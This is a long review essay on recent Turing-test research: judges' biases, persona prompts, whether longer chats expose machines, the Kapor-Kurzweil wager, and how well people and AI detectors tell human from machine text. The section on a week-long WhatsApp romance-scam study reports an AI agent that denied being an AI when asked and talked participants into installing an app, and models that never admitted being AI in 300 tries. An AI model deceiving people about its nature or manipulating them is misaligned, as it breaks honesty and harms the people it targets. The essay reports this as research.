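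In Finland, judges did somewhat better when they used their knowledge of language models' limits and habits. They gave 29 percentage points more right verdicts than wrong ones, but this fell just short of statistical significance. When they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or routines, the margin was 14 points and just reached significance. That result seems to conflict with the San Diego finding about human experiences, but the two teams sorted their material differently, and a specific memory may be harder to fake than a universal feeling.

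### Untrained judges with nothing at stake

Marcus argues that fooling ordinary people for a few minutes does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, makes a related point using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person has no particular wish to expose the machine, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert tries to find what it lacks. A machine may pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a machine has passed "the" Turing test.

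The San Diego and Prolific games were mostly friendly conversations, with small talk in 61% of games and reasoning questions in 12%. Jones and Bergen defend their use of lay judges by saying that Turing never specified who the interrogators should be and that people usually take him to mean lay judges. Temtsin and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the study, point out that in 1952 Turing said the judges should not be experts on machines. This settles whether the experiment was a fair version of Turing's test, but not whether experts would have done better.

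Neither age, self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups. But very few people in either group are likely to have practised exposing machines, and nobody told the interrogators when they were wrong. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting people practise with feedback.

They also suggest offering incentives, since the undergraduates received the same course credit whether or not they paid attention. Wellyanto and colleagues did this in a version of their impersonation game with only human players. Each round carried a $10 prize, which the interrogator and the real target split if the interrogator guessed right, and which the impersonator took if not. Jones and Bergen's games had no such prize. Stronger incentives might have improved the human witnesses as well as the interrogators,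 because a witness who wants to win has a reason to mention something that only a fellow student would know.

Another weakness of online studies, raised by Temtsin and colleagues, is that the experimenters cannot see where the players are or what is distracting them. Distracted human witnesses might explain GPT-4.5's lead, though distracted interrogators cannot. A witness who takes a phone call during a game may send slow or careless replies, and the interrogator may then judge the machine to be the human. This could have raised GPT-4.5's score, but the published results don't show by how much.

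The interrogators were also strangers to the witnesses. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) therefore treats the results as evidence that a model can pass as some person or other in a short text chat, which is different from passing as a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested that harder task with a language model that they gave ten years of one team member's private messages. In each of ten rounds, an interrogator who knew the team member had to choose between the model and a human friend, both pretending to be that team member. Interrogators chose the model in seven rounds. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about a third of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that a model can compete with a friend as an impersonator. The game also gave players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep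 them from asking what they had given each other for their last birthday.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans, but the models had no lead over real people comparable to GPT-4.5's.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.87. Human or Not players had a d′ of the same size, but positive. The interrogators noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but most of them took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

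Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators cannot observe humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people chat and how an AI chats. A machine can beat a real person by better matching the interrogator's idea of a person or by differing more from their idea of an AI. A polite, careful adult who types in full sentences may match the interrogator's idea of an AI rather well.

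The human witnesses were not told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen concede that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. This weakens the claim that the model was "more human than human", since it compares a coached player with an uncoached one. It weakens the claim that the model passed less, because an impostor outside the laboratory needs to be indistinguishable from real people, who do not follow a script for sounding human.

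Another objection is that a machine that wins 73% of the time is distinguishable from people and has therefore failed. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, one might win most of the games because of their personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. This is reasonable, but they ran no games between two people, which would show whether a 73% win rate is within the ordinary human range.

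The Finnish test provides the clearest evidence that judges' expectations misled them. In 23 assessments, judges explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of these were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges who were merely inattentive would have been right about as often as wrong. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of a judge who asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided that the other answer was the human's because it lacked a comma and used the Finnish equivalent of "gonna".

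In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable way to expose an outsider. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a judge needs realistic expectations of AI as well as knowledge of the community. Jones and Bergen likewise expect results to change as people revise their ideas about machines. An interrogator who knew the San Diego and Prolific results could have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona by judging the witness who seemed less human to be the human. The same strategy would have been right in only 36% of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona.

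## Whether longer conversation exposes the machine

GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in games of at most five minutes, and critics such as Gary Marcus doubt that a machine could keep up the imitation for hours. A longer conversation gives the interrogator more text to judge and the machine more chances to make a mistake, but the extra time helps only if the later messages contain evidence that the earlier ones did not.

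### How clues add up

Suppose each message from a witness leaves a faint impression of machine-likeness, and judging by one message alone would give a sensitivity of d′. If the interrogator adds up the impressions from n messages, the average gap between machines and humans grows to nd′. Random variation grows more slowly as long as the messages are independent, because accidents in different messages partly cancel out. The total then has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity after n messages:

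d′ₙ = d′√n

Four times as many messages would double the sensitivity, and even a very faint clue would expose any machine in the end.

In practice, messages from one witness are not independent. A person who happens to write stiffly will do so throughout, so the twentieth message repeats the misleading impression of the first instead of correcting it. If any two impressions of the same witness have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total rises to n + n(n − 1)ρ, and the formula becomes:

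d′ₙ = d′√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This cannot exceed d′/√ρ, however long the conversation lasts. The table shows how often an interrogator would pick the right witness in a three-party test if each message had a d′ of 0.2. The median conversation length was eight messages in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and 22 in their 15-minute games.

| Messages | Independent clues (ρ = 0) | Correlated clues (ρ = 0.2) |
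|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 60% |
| 22 | 75% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 62% |

This illustration uses invented values of d′ and ρ, and the sum counts every message as a clue, although the interrogator writes about half of them. It still shows that a modest correlation is enough to make most of the extra time useless.

The formula also assumes that the clues lead interrogators toward the right answer. Most of those who judged GPT-4.5 with its persona were led toward the wrong one, and for them more messages of the same kind would mean more mistakes. But the formula also leaves out clues that appear only when messages are compared, such as a witness who claims to be an only child at the start and mentions a sister at the end. Those clues are the best reason to expect a longer conversation to help interrogators.

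### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen tested the objection by tripling the time limit. They recruited 205 online workers, who completed 396 games, and did not let anyone finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games (89 of 150), LLaMA in 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA in 17% (16 of 95).

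Both language models passed again. The result for LLaMA is compatible with a true win rate of about 48% to 63%, so interrogators with 15 minutes could have been right at most about 52% of the time. That is well below the 75% expected in the illustration if clues were independent.

Extra time may still have helped a little. Among online workers, LLaMA's win rate had been 65% in the five-minute games and ELIZA's 27%, so both fell by about ten points. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but chance would produce a combined drop that large only about 3% of the time. The two sets of games came from separate experiments, so something other than time may have changed. Against LLaMA, interrogators improved only from being wrong in most games to being close to guessing. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the models passed by a narrower margin than before and ask whether an even longer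 test, or one with no time limit, would reverse the outcome. GPT-5's 59% doesn't settle the question, because either the change of model or the change of length could explain why it scored lower than GPT-4.5.

Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In the five-minute games, accuracy was higher in longer games against LLaMA but lower in longer games against ELIZA. Those interrogators could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the long ELIZA games were probably the ones in which the interrogator was puzzled. Comparing long and short games within one study is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of time. Fixing the length avoids this problem, but an interrogator who had decided after two minutes had to sit through the other 13.

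Temtsin and colleagues describe a "stealing time" strategy, in which a chatbot writes long answers so that the interrogator has time for fewer questions. The 300-character limit on messages in the five-minute games largely prevented this, but a test with a fixed duration and no such limit would be vulnerable.

### Readers who get more to read

Interrogators who chat for longer may waste the extra time on small talk. Researchers can avoid this by having judges read finished conversations of different lengths. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit discussions and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment. The copy kept the usernames, the order of replies and roughly the number of words in each comment, so only the wording differed. Participants saw the two versions side by side, cut to the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and were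 asked to pick the human one.

The 203 participants included in the analysis were right 61% of the time, and did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that longer threads would be easier, but found no significant effect of length (p = 0.36). Their estimate amounts to a gain of about four percentage points between one comment and 16, but the data are also consistent with a small loss or a gain of 13 points, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit.

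When Bouleimen and colleagues compared the lengths separately, accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell to near chance at 16. Only the eight-comment threads differed significantly from single comments, so the peak may be random variation. They suggest that readers got tired, or that a long thread contains enough natural-sounding variety to make its origin hard to detect. Fatigue is plausible for paid participants who had to read six pairs of threads, and it would affect any long test in which the judge has little reason to care. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse by voice, also found that the length of a dialogue did not by itself significantly change the chance of passing.

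### When the machine drifts

An older study, *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024), found that conversation length had a large effect. It gave language models 100 turns of a real person's chat history to imitate. To avoid exhausting human volunteers, it then had each model write both sides of another 100 turns before chatting with a human for a final ten. 236 judges compared short stretches of these human-machine conversations with conversations between two humans on the same topic.

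Judges who read three turns mistook GPT-4 for the human 51.9% of the time. The rate fell to 38.9% with ten turns and 13.3% with the 100 simulated turns. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it fell from 51.8% at three turns to 7.1% at 100. Language models used as judges were much worse at identifying the machine, and GPT-4 still mistook its own output for a human's 36% of the time after the longest conversations.

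These two drops have different causes. Between three and ten turns, the judges had more text to examine, which is the usual reason for expecting longer conversations to expose the machine. After the simulated turns, they again saw only ten, but the machine's writing had changed, and its messages had grown longer than the real person's. By then, the machine had written half of the conversation it was supposed to imitate, so any small departure from the person's style would carry into the next message and grow.

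A person's style also drifts over a long chat, but a person doesn't have to reread the conversation to remember who they are. A language model works only from the text it is given, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. When a conversation outgrows that limit, or the developer shortens it to save money, the model loses earlier details unless another program stores them and puts them back. The collapse in Wu and colleagues' test therefore reflects how they fed text to the models as much as it reflects the models themselves, all of which are now more than two years old. A more careful system could keep referring back to the original person's messages and keep notes on what it had said.

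### A week on WhatsApp

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues built such a system to study romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust before proposing a fraudulent investment. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. Participants did not know that one partner was a trained human and the other an AI agent. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic and lasted seven days. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

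Each morning the agent received a new prompt containing a backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every previous day and the last 20 messages. Other software broke its replies into short bursts, added typing errors, delayed them by minutes and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. The agent also went offline at night. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and GPT-4o wrote the summaries.

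A summary keeps the outline of a conversation but loses details, and the agent forgot a participant's name and at times introduced itself again. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Some briefly suspected an AI, usually because their partner knew so much. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. The researchers later gave three commercial models the same persona and put five direct questions and challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to each model 20 times. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

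In a survey after the seventh day, participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007). They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or about ten people and four. The two partners recommended different apps with different pretexts, which may account for some of the gap. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers, and chatted as part of their regular work. They may have had less time and shown less enthusiasm than the AI.

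A long relationship also gives the machine more information about the other person, which it saves in its notes and can use in its next reply. Participants called it a good listener, and one said that talking to it was "almost addictive". Someone who has spent five pleasant days with a new friend has a reason to explain away a forgotten name, which an interrogator in a Turing test would treat as evidence of a machine.

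At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the participants must have had enough evidence to identify the machine. They had not used it because they saw no reason to ask whether either partner was an AI. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias. That can explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not how participants picked the right partner, since they were told only that one of the two was an AI.

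This is better accuracy than interrogators managed in any of Jones and Bergen's persona games, but the week of conversation may not be the reason. Nobody asked the participants after the first day, when they might have done just as well. The model was also older, and it wasn't competing with a human trying to prove their humanity, which could also explain the difference. An experiment that revealed the set-up to some people after one day and to others after seven would show whether the longer conversation helps.

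*Identity from the Outside* argues that such an experiment should vary the number of messages and the time they span separately. Ten thousand messages in a week mainly test consistency, while ten messages over six months test whether events in the witness's life have a lasting effect on it. A friend who lost a job in March, for example, should not be cheerfully indifferent to the subject in June. The paper notes that failures of memory and continuity are among the main complaints of long-term users of AI companions. But these users already know they are talking to an AI, so their complaints do not show how soon an unsuspecting person would notice. As of July 2026, its author knew of no study in which judges dealt with an imitation of a person for weeks or months to find out when they detected it.

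Romance scams do last that long, but the victim is often writing to a person who uses AI to help with the replies. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all reported that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely pasted in a victim's messages and had it draft, translate or polish the replies. None of the insiders described an operation that had handed all of the trust-building to AI. The main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

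### Imitating someone the judge knows

A judge can also have talked with one of the players for years before the test begins. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator knows the target, the person the other player tries to impersonate. All three share one chat room for up to ten minutes.

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. Interrogators identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), not significantly better than chance. In each of the three closest groups, interrogators were right either every time or never, perhaps because someone who knows a friend well can also imitate that friend well. With so few groups, this pattern may be a coincidence.

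For the AI version, the lead author supplied 434,085 messages that he and 2,949 other people had exchanged since 2013. Before each reply, the system searched this archive for the 50 passages most relevant to the current chat. It passed them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the author's personality scores, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The system then waited and typed at a human pace, taking about 25 seconds per reply.

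Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for six and a half years on average, took part in pairs. They believed all the players were human. They chose the AI over a human friend in 7 of 10 games and the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The author had to play two games at once whenever he faced the AI, which may have made him seem less like himself.

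The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores because they show which clues took time to appear. The AI had learned the author's expressions but overused them. One participant noticed the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, which counted against the AI even though the greeting had seemed convincing at first. Another saw the same pair of emojis repeatedly. A third noticed that the AI wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, whereas the author saves it for the end. A single message would not have revealed these patterns, so in this case at least, a longer conversation supplied new clues.

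Other clues came from the shared past. The real author mentioned a bachelor party in New Orleans, and a friend who had been there recognised him by it. The AI had seen the same exchange but did not take up the subject. It also acted out of character by not pushing back when a friend called it incompetent. When asked at the end, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI, so people often attributed even the errors they noticed to an odd day or a bad human impostor.

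Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods of imitating a person failed to fool acquaintances but did much better with strangers. This suggests that knowing someone for years can help a judge more than extra minutes of questioning. But the Personal Imitation Game banned the most useful questions, those about private memories, which real friends could ask.

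### The bet on a two-hour test

The longest test that anyone has specified in detail comes from a 2002 wager between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

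The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) call for three judges and four candidates: one computer and three humans whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. Two hours is 16 times the 7.5 minutes that is each witness's share of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. All the candidates may invent a life story.

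The computer has to pass two tests. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking rule leaves a lot to luck. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random, each candidate would have a 9/16 chance (about 56%) of finishing in the top two, slightly better than even because medians can tie. A perfect imitation would fail a single trial 44% of the time on the ranking alone. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not say how many the computer must pass. With random rankings, it would pass the ranking in at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but in all three only 18% of the time. The three-member committee that runs the test would have to decide how many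 passes to require, and that decision could matter as much as the quality of the machine.

No test that language models have passed so far follows these rules, so none decides the bet. Kurzweil did not rush to claim victory when Eugene Goostman made headlines. He found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2026 he stood by his forecast of around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

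The most recent datable forecasts for the bet are from late 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people had answered Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Two play-money markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave him only 52% and 55%. This wide gap is less surprising given that the outcome depends on a committee and a noisy ranking as well as on progress in AI.

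Forecasters also disagreed about when a machine would pass demanding tests with other rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a central estimate of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which concerns a "high quality, adversarial" test, had an expected year of 2032.

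## What human judges miss and machine judges catch

Interrogators can score 50% for two reasons. The machine's output may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a person's, so that no judge could do better than guess, or it may contain a clue that the interrogators overlook or misread. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. An ordinary Turing test produces the same score in both cases.

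Training human judges or replacing them with software helps only if the content contains a clue to find. Researchers can check for one by giving the same material to another judge. If that judge succeeds, this shows that there is a clue, but a failure doesn't rule one out.

### Two answers to the same story

Zhao and colleagues took eight stories from the Strange Stories test, a psychological test of how well someone understands what other people think and intend. Each story involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about a character. People and GPT-4 answered the questions. The researchers kept only the answers that showed a correct understanding of the character, so that judges could not identify the author by faulty reasoning. They then made 119 pairs, each with a GPT-4 answer and a person's answer to the same story. They later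 repeated the procedure with GPT-5 and a new group of people, which gave them another 120 pairs.

Each judge read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's, and all then explained their choice in writing. The human judges were 3,824 online workers, who made one choice each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that included its own answers.

To find out how much evidence the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of each one, including its length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and variety of vocabulary. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that adds up the weighted differences between two answers to estimate which is the human's. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did,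 although nobody had told either model to imitate one. Its answers were still easy to tell from human ones by measurement. The features came from the judges' own explanations, so at least some judges already knew to look for these clues.

The judges did much worse than the classifier, with one exception:

| AI answers from | Judge | Asked to pick | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct choices, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
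| GPT-4 | People | The AI | 1.36 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | People | The human | 1.10 | 70% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The AI | 0.79 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | The human | −1.11 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | People | The AI | 0.77 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | People | The human | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | The AI | 2.09 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | The human | 2.01 | 90% |

These d′ values can't be compared with those for single witnesses. Zhao and colleagues computed d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only four verdicts in each order, and corrected for perfect scores, so even a judge who made no mistakes would score only about 2.56. The estimates in the last column allow for this and are rounded to the nearest five points.

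When the AI text came from GPT-5 instead of GPT-4, people's accuracy at picking the human fell most of the way to chance, while the classifier's fell only about six points. So most of the evidence was still in the text, but people were not using it. As a judge, GPT-5 came close to the classifier's accuracy without any training on labelled pairs.

Human judges' main mistake was relying on length. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and judges correctly took the longer answer as the AI's. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer, but judges still gave weight to length. They made little use of two other clues, which were that GPT-5 used denser punctuation and made fewer typing errors. They seem to have learned what AI sounds like from earlier models.

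People did better when asked to pick the AI text than when asked to pick the human one, particularly against GPT-5, even though choosing one settles the other. Someone choosing between two texts would therefore do well to ask which one a machine wrote. Perhaps the question changes what judges look for, and people have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how people ordinarily write.

As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. This helped it find the AI, but it was wrong about 70% of the time when looking for the human. Length was the most informative feature, but GPT-4 took a longer answer as a sign of AI in one task and of a human in the other.

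GPT-5 used the clues correctly under both questions but was worse at explaining how. It described an analytical tone, easy sentences and plenty of detail as signs of AI writing, but when choosing, it treated them as signs of human writing. People's explanations matched their own choices better, even though their choices were worse. Someone who tried to learn detection from GPT-5's explanations would therefore learn some rules backwards.

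GPT-5 judged only pairs that included its own answers, so it may have had an advantage in recognising its own style. GPT-4 also judged pairs that included its own answers and did badly, so familiarity with the style is not enough. The experiment does not show how well GPT-5 would identify another company's model, or how well it would identify disguised answers, since each model answered in its ordinary style.

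### Machine judges and the persona

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. Each pair had one human witness and one machine, and the machines included disguised models. The interrogators in those games had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Among general-purpose language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 78%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 76%. Neither had been trained on labelled games.

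Some language models cannot do this. GPT-4 scored 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 47%, both consistent with guessing. With reasoning switched on, Haiku scored 45%, which is lower than guessing would usually produce. GPT-3.5 scored 40%, which is too low over 557 pairs to be explained by chance. It responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion, as did most of the interrogators who questioned GPT-4.5 with its persona. Newer and larger models generally did better, but giving a model more time to reason helped only a little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58% at its maximum reasoning setting.

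The persona prompt removed most of the best language models' advantage:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were almost perfect against machines that wrote in their default style. Against the persona, they still beat chance and did about 18 or 19 points better than the interrogators, but the persona fooled them too, and they weren't accurate enough to be of much use. Hager and colleagues suggest that language models judge by qualities such as coherence and conversational flow, which a persona can imitate.

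GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona. The prompt told the model to drop apostrophes and full stops and keep most replies under five words, but the model still chose the words, and apparently that left a detectable pattern. The pattern was therefore present in most of the games that fooled people. Hager and colleagues also confirmed this by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled chats. It scored 78% on chats it had not seen. A classifier that only counted the witnesses' words scored 47%, so the pattern does not lie in vocabulary alone.

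GPTZero identified ELIZA, whose lines a person wrote, in only 59% of 61 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time, as most people would after reading a few lines. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. Without ELIZA's games, GPTZero's accuracy works out at about 93%.

None of the judges became steadily more accurate as chats got longer. Across chats grouped by length, GPTZero's accuracy ranged from 79% to 100%, GPT-5.5's from 72% to 88% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 59% to 86%. The groups with the longest chats contained few games, and the mix of machines and personas varied between groups, so these ranges provide little evidence of how an extra message affects accuracy.

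The comparison between the software and the interrogators is slightly unfair to both. The software read finished transcripts and had the benefit of a person's questions, while that person had to type to two witnesses under a time limit. But the software couldn't follow up a suspicious answer as the interrogators could. The best language models were also released after the witnesses they judged, so their training data may have included text by those witnesses. Hager and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest testing judges against models of the same age.

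### Why a pair is easier than a single text

GPTZero was much more accurate when it compared two chats than when it labelled one. When it labelled each witness separately as human or AI, it was right 77% of the time. Hager and colleagues then gave it both chats from a game and took the one with the higher "human" score as the human's, which raised its accuracy to 89% on the same chats.

The bell-curve model predicts most of this gain. If GPTZero makes both kinds of error equally often, 77% accuracy on single chats corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. In paired choices, the same d′ gives an accuracy of Φ(1.5/√2), or about 86%.

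The remaining three points or so probably have two causes. First, a single verdict depends on a threshold, and GPTZero's may suit essays better than short, slangy messages, while a paired choice depends only on which score is higher. Second, the same interrogator wrote to both witnesses, often with the same opening question. If talk about video games makes any witness look more like a machine, it raises both scores and the effect cancels out.

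Someone who receives a suspicious message usually has no matching human message to compare it with, so 77% is closer to the relevant figure than 89%. Even the 77% comes from a test in which half the witnesses were machines.

### Trained classifiers against untrained people

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine judges on a much wider range of tasks. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges. In most tests, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or an AI.

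Three of the tasks used language: writing a caption for a picture, naming a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three concerned vision: naming the main colour in a picture, listing three things in it, and looking at it while a camera recorded the movements of the eyes. (An AI system "looks" by predicting where a person's gaze would go.) The 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results for human judges:

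| Task | Human answers labelled human | AI answers labelled AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Judges' average accuracies all lie between 53% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the language tasks, judges tended to answer "human", so they appear fairly accurate on human answers and worse than chance on AI ones.

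Most of the machine judges were simple classifiers. For the captions, a language model turned each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and the classifier learned to separate human from AI captions using those numbers. It correctly labelled 72% of human captions and 83% of AI ones without access to the pictures. For conversations, the classifier was given only one sentence at a time and correctly labelled 65% of human sentences and 67% of AI ones. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest system for people to recognise in conversation and the easiest for the classifier, so its sentences contained clues that people missed.

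The classifiers' advantage varied by task. In an earlier version of the paper, by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, the classifiers beat people by more than 20 percentage points on average at judging eye movements and lists of objects, but people were better at judging colours.

Zhang and colleagues point out that they trained the classifiers on labelled examples, while most of the human judges got no training. To make the comparison fairer, they gave some people practice trials with feedback and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, worse on word associations, objects and eye movements, and about equally well on conversations. The wide gap in the main experiment is therefore partly due to training, although the classifiers seem to have found something in objects and eye movements that people do not readily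 see.

The classifiers also lost accuracy on answers from AI systems that weren't in their training data. They still did better than people on captions and word associations, but slightly worse on conversations. Anyone who relies on such a classifier would have to keep retraining it as new models appear.

Judges who could ask their own questions did far better than those who read finished conversations. In a live version of the test, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo and then chose between them. The judges were right every time, even when the person tried to pass as a machine. Some questions made the model say it was an AI, and the timing and length of its replies may also have helped judges identify it. Judges began to make mistakes when Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Both models are now old, but the contrast with the finished conversations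 shows that a transcript can lack a clue simply because nobody asked the question that would have revealed it.

### Seven chatbots that caught three AIs

In October 2026, Agarwal reported an apparently opposite result in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*. Researchers tested whether seven chatbots could tell humans from AI, and the chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

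If each test involved one AI, the true positive rate was 3%, whereas flipping a coin would have caught about 49 AIs. The chatbots must therefore have called nearly every AI participant human, but their sensitivity (d′) also depends on how often they wrongly called people AI. If they made that mistake with 3% of people, their d′ was 0 and they had no skill. But if they made it with only one person in a thousand, their d′ was about 1.2, and they would be right about 80% of the time when choosing which of a pair was the AI.

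A judge can call every participant human only in some test formats. Zhao et al. and Hager et al. told their judges that exactly one of two texts came from a person, so the judges could not answer "both are human". A chatbot that judges participants one at a time, or in a group of unknown make-up, can call all of them human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, for example, people and language models talked in rooms of four for three minutes, and each then named the humans without knowing how many there were. A chatbot that treats participants as human by default, or avoids calling anyone a machine, will catch few machines under such rules, even if it could pick the human from a pair.

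Disguise could also have contributed, since even Claude Opus 4.6 was right only 59% of the time against a persona. But 59% is still better than chance, so a good disguise alone would not bring a judge down to three in 98. The result shows that someone who asks a chatbot "is this person human?" may get "yes" almost regardless of the truth.

### People who read better than others

Most of the older evidence suggests that people are poor at detecting AI-generated content. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a review of studies on text, sound, pictures and video. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. They did best with sound, at 62%, and worst with text, at 52%. Newer generators have since replaced the ones used in those experiments, so these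 averages describe past performance, and current figures differ by medium.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) gives one reason why people are poor at detecting AI-written text. In the study, 4,600 people judged whether personal profiles like those on job, home-rental and dating sites were written by a human or an AI, and they did no better than chance. They took "I", contractions such as "don't" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these were poor guides. Because these mistakes were predictable, the researchers could select AI profiles that used the favoured cues, and people judged those profiles human more often than profiles that people had written. Two years later, GPT-4.5's persona, with its slang and missing full stops, fooled interrogators in much the same way.

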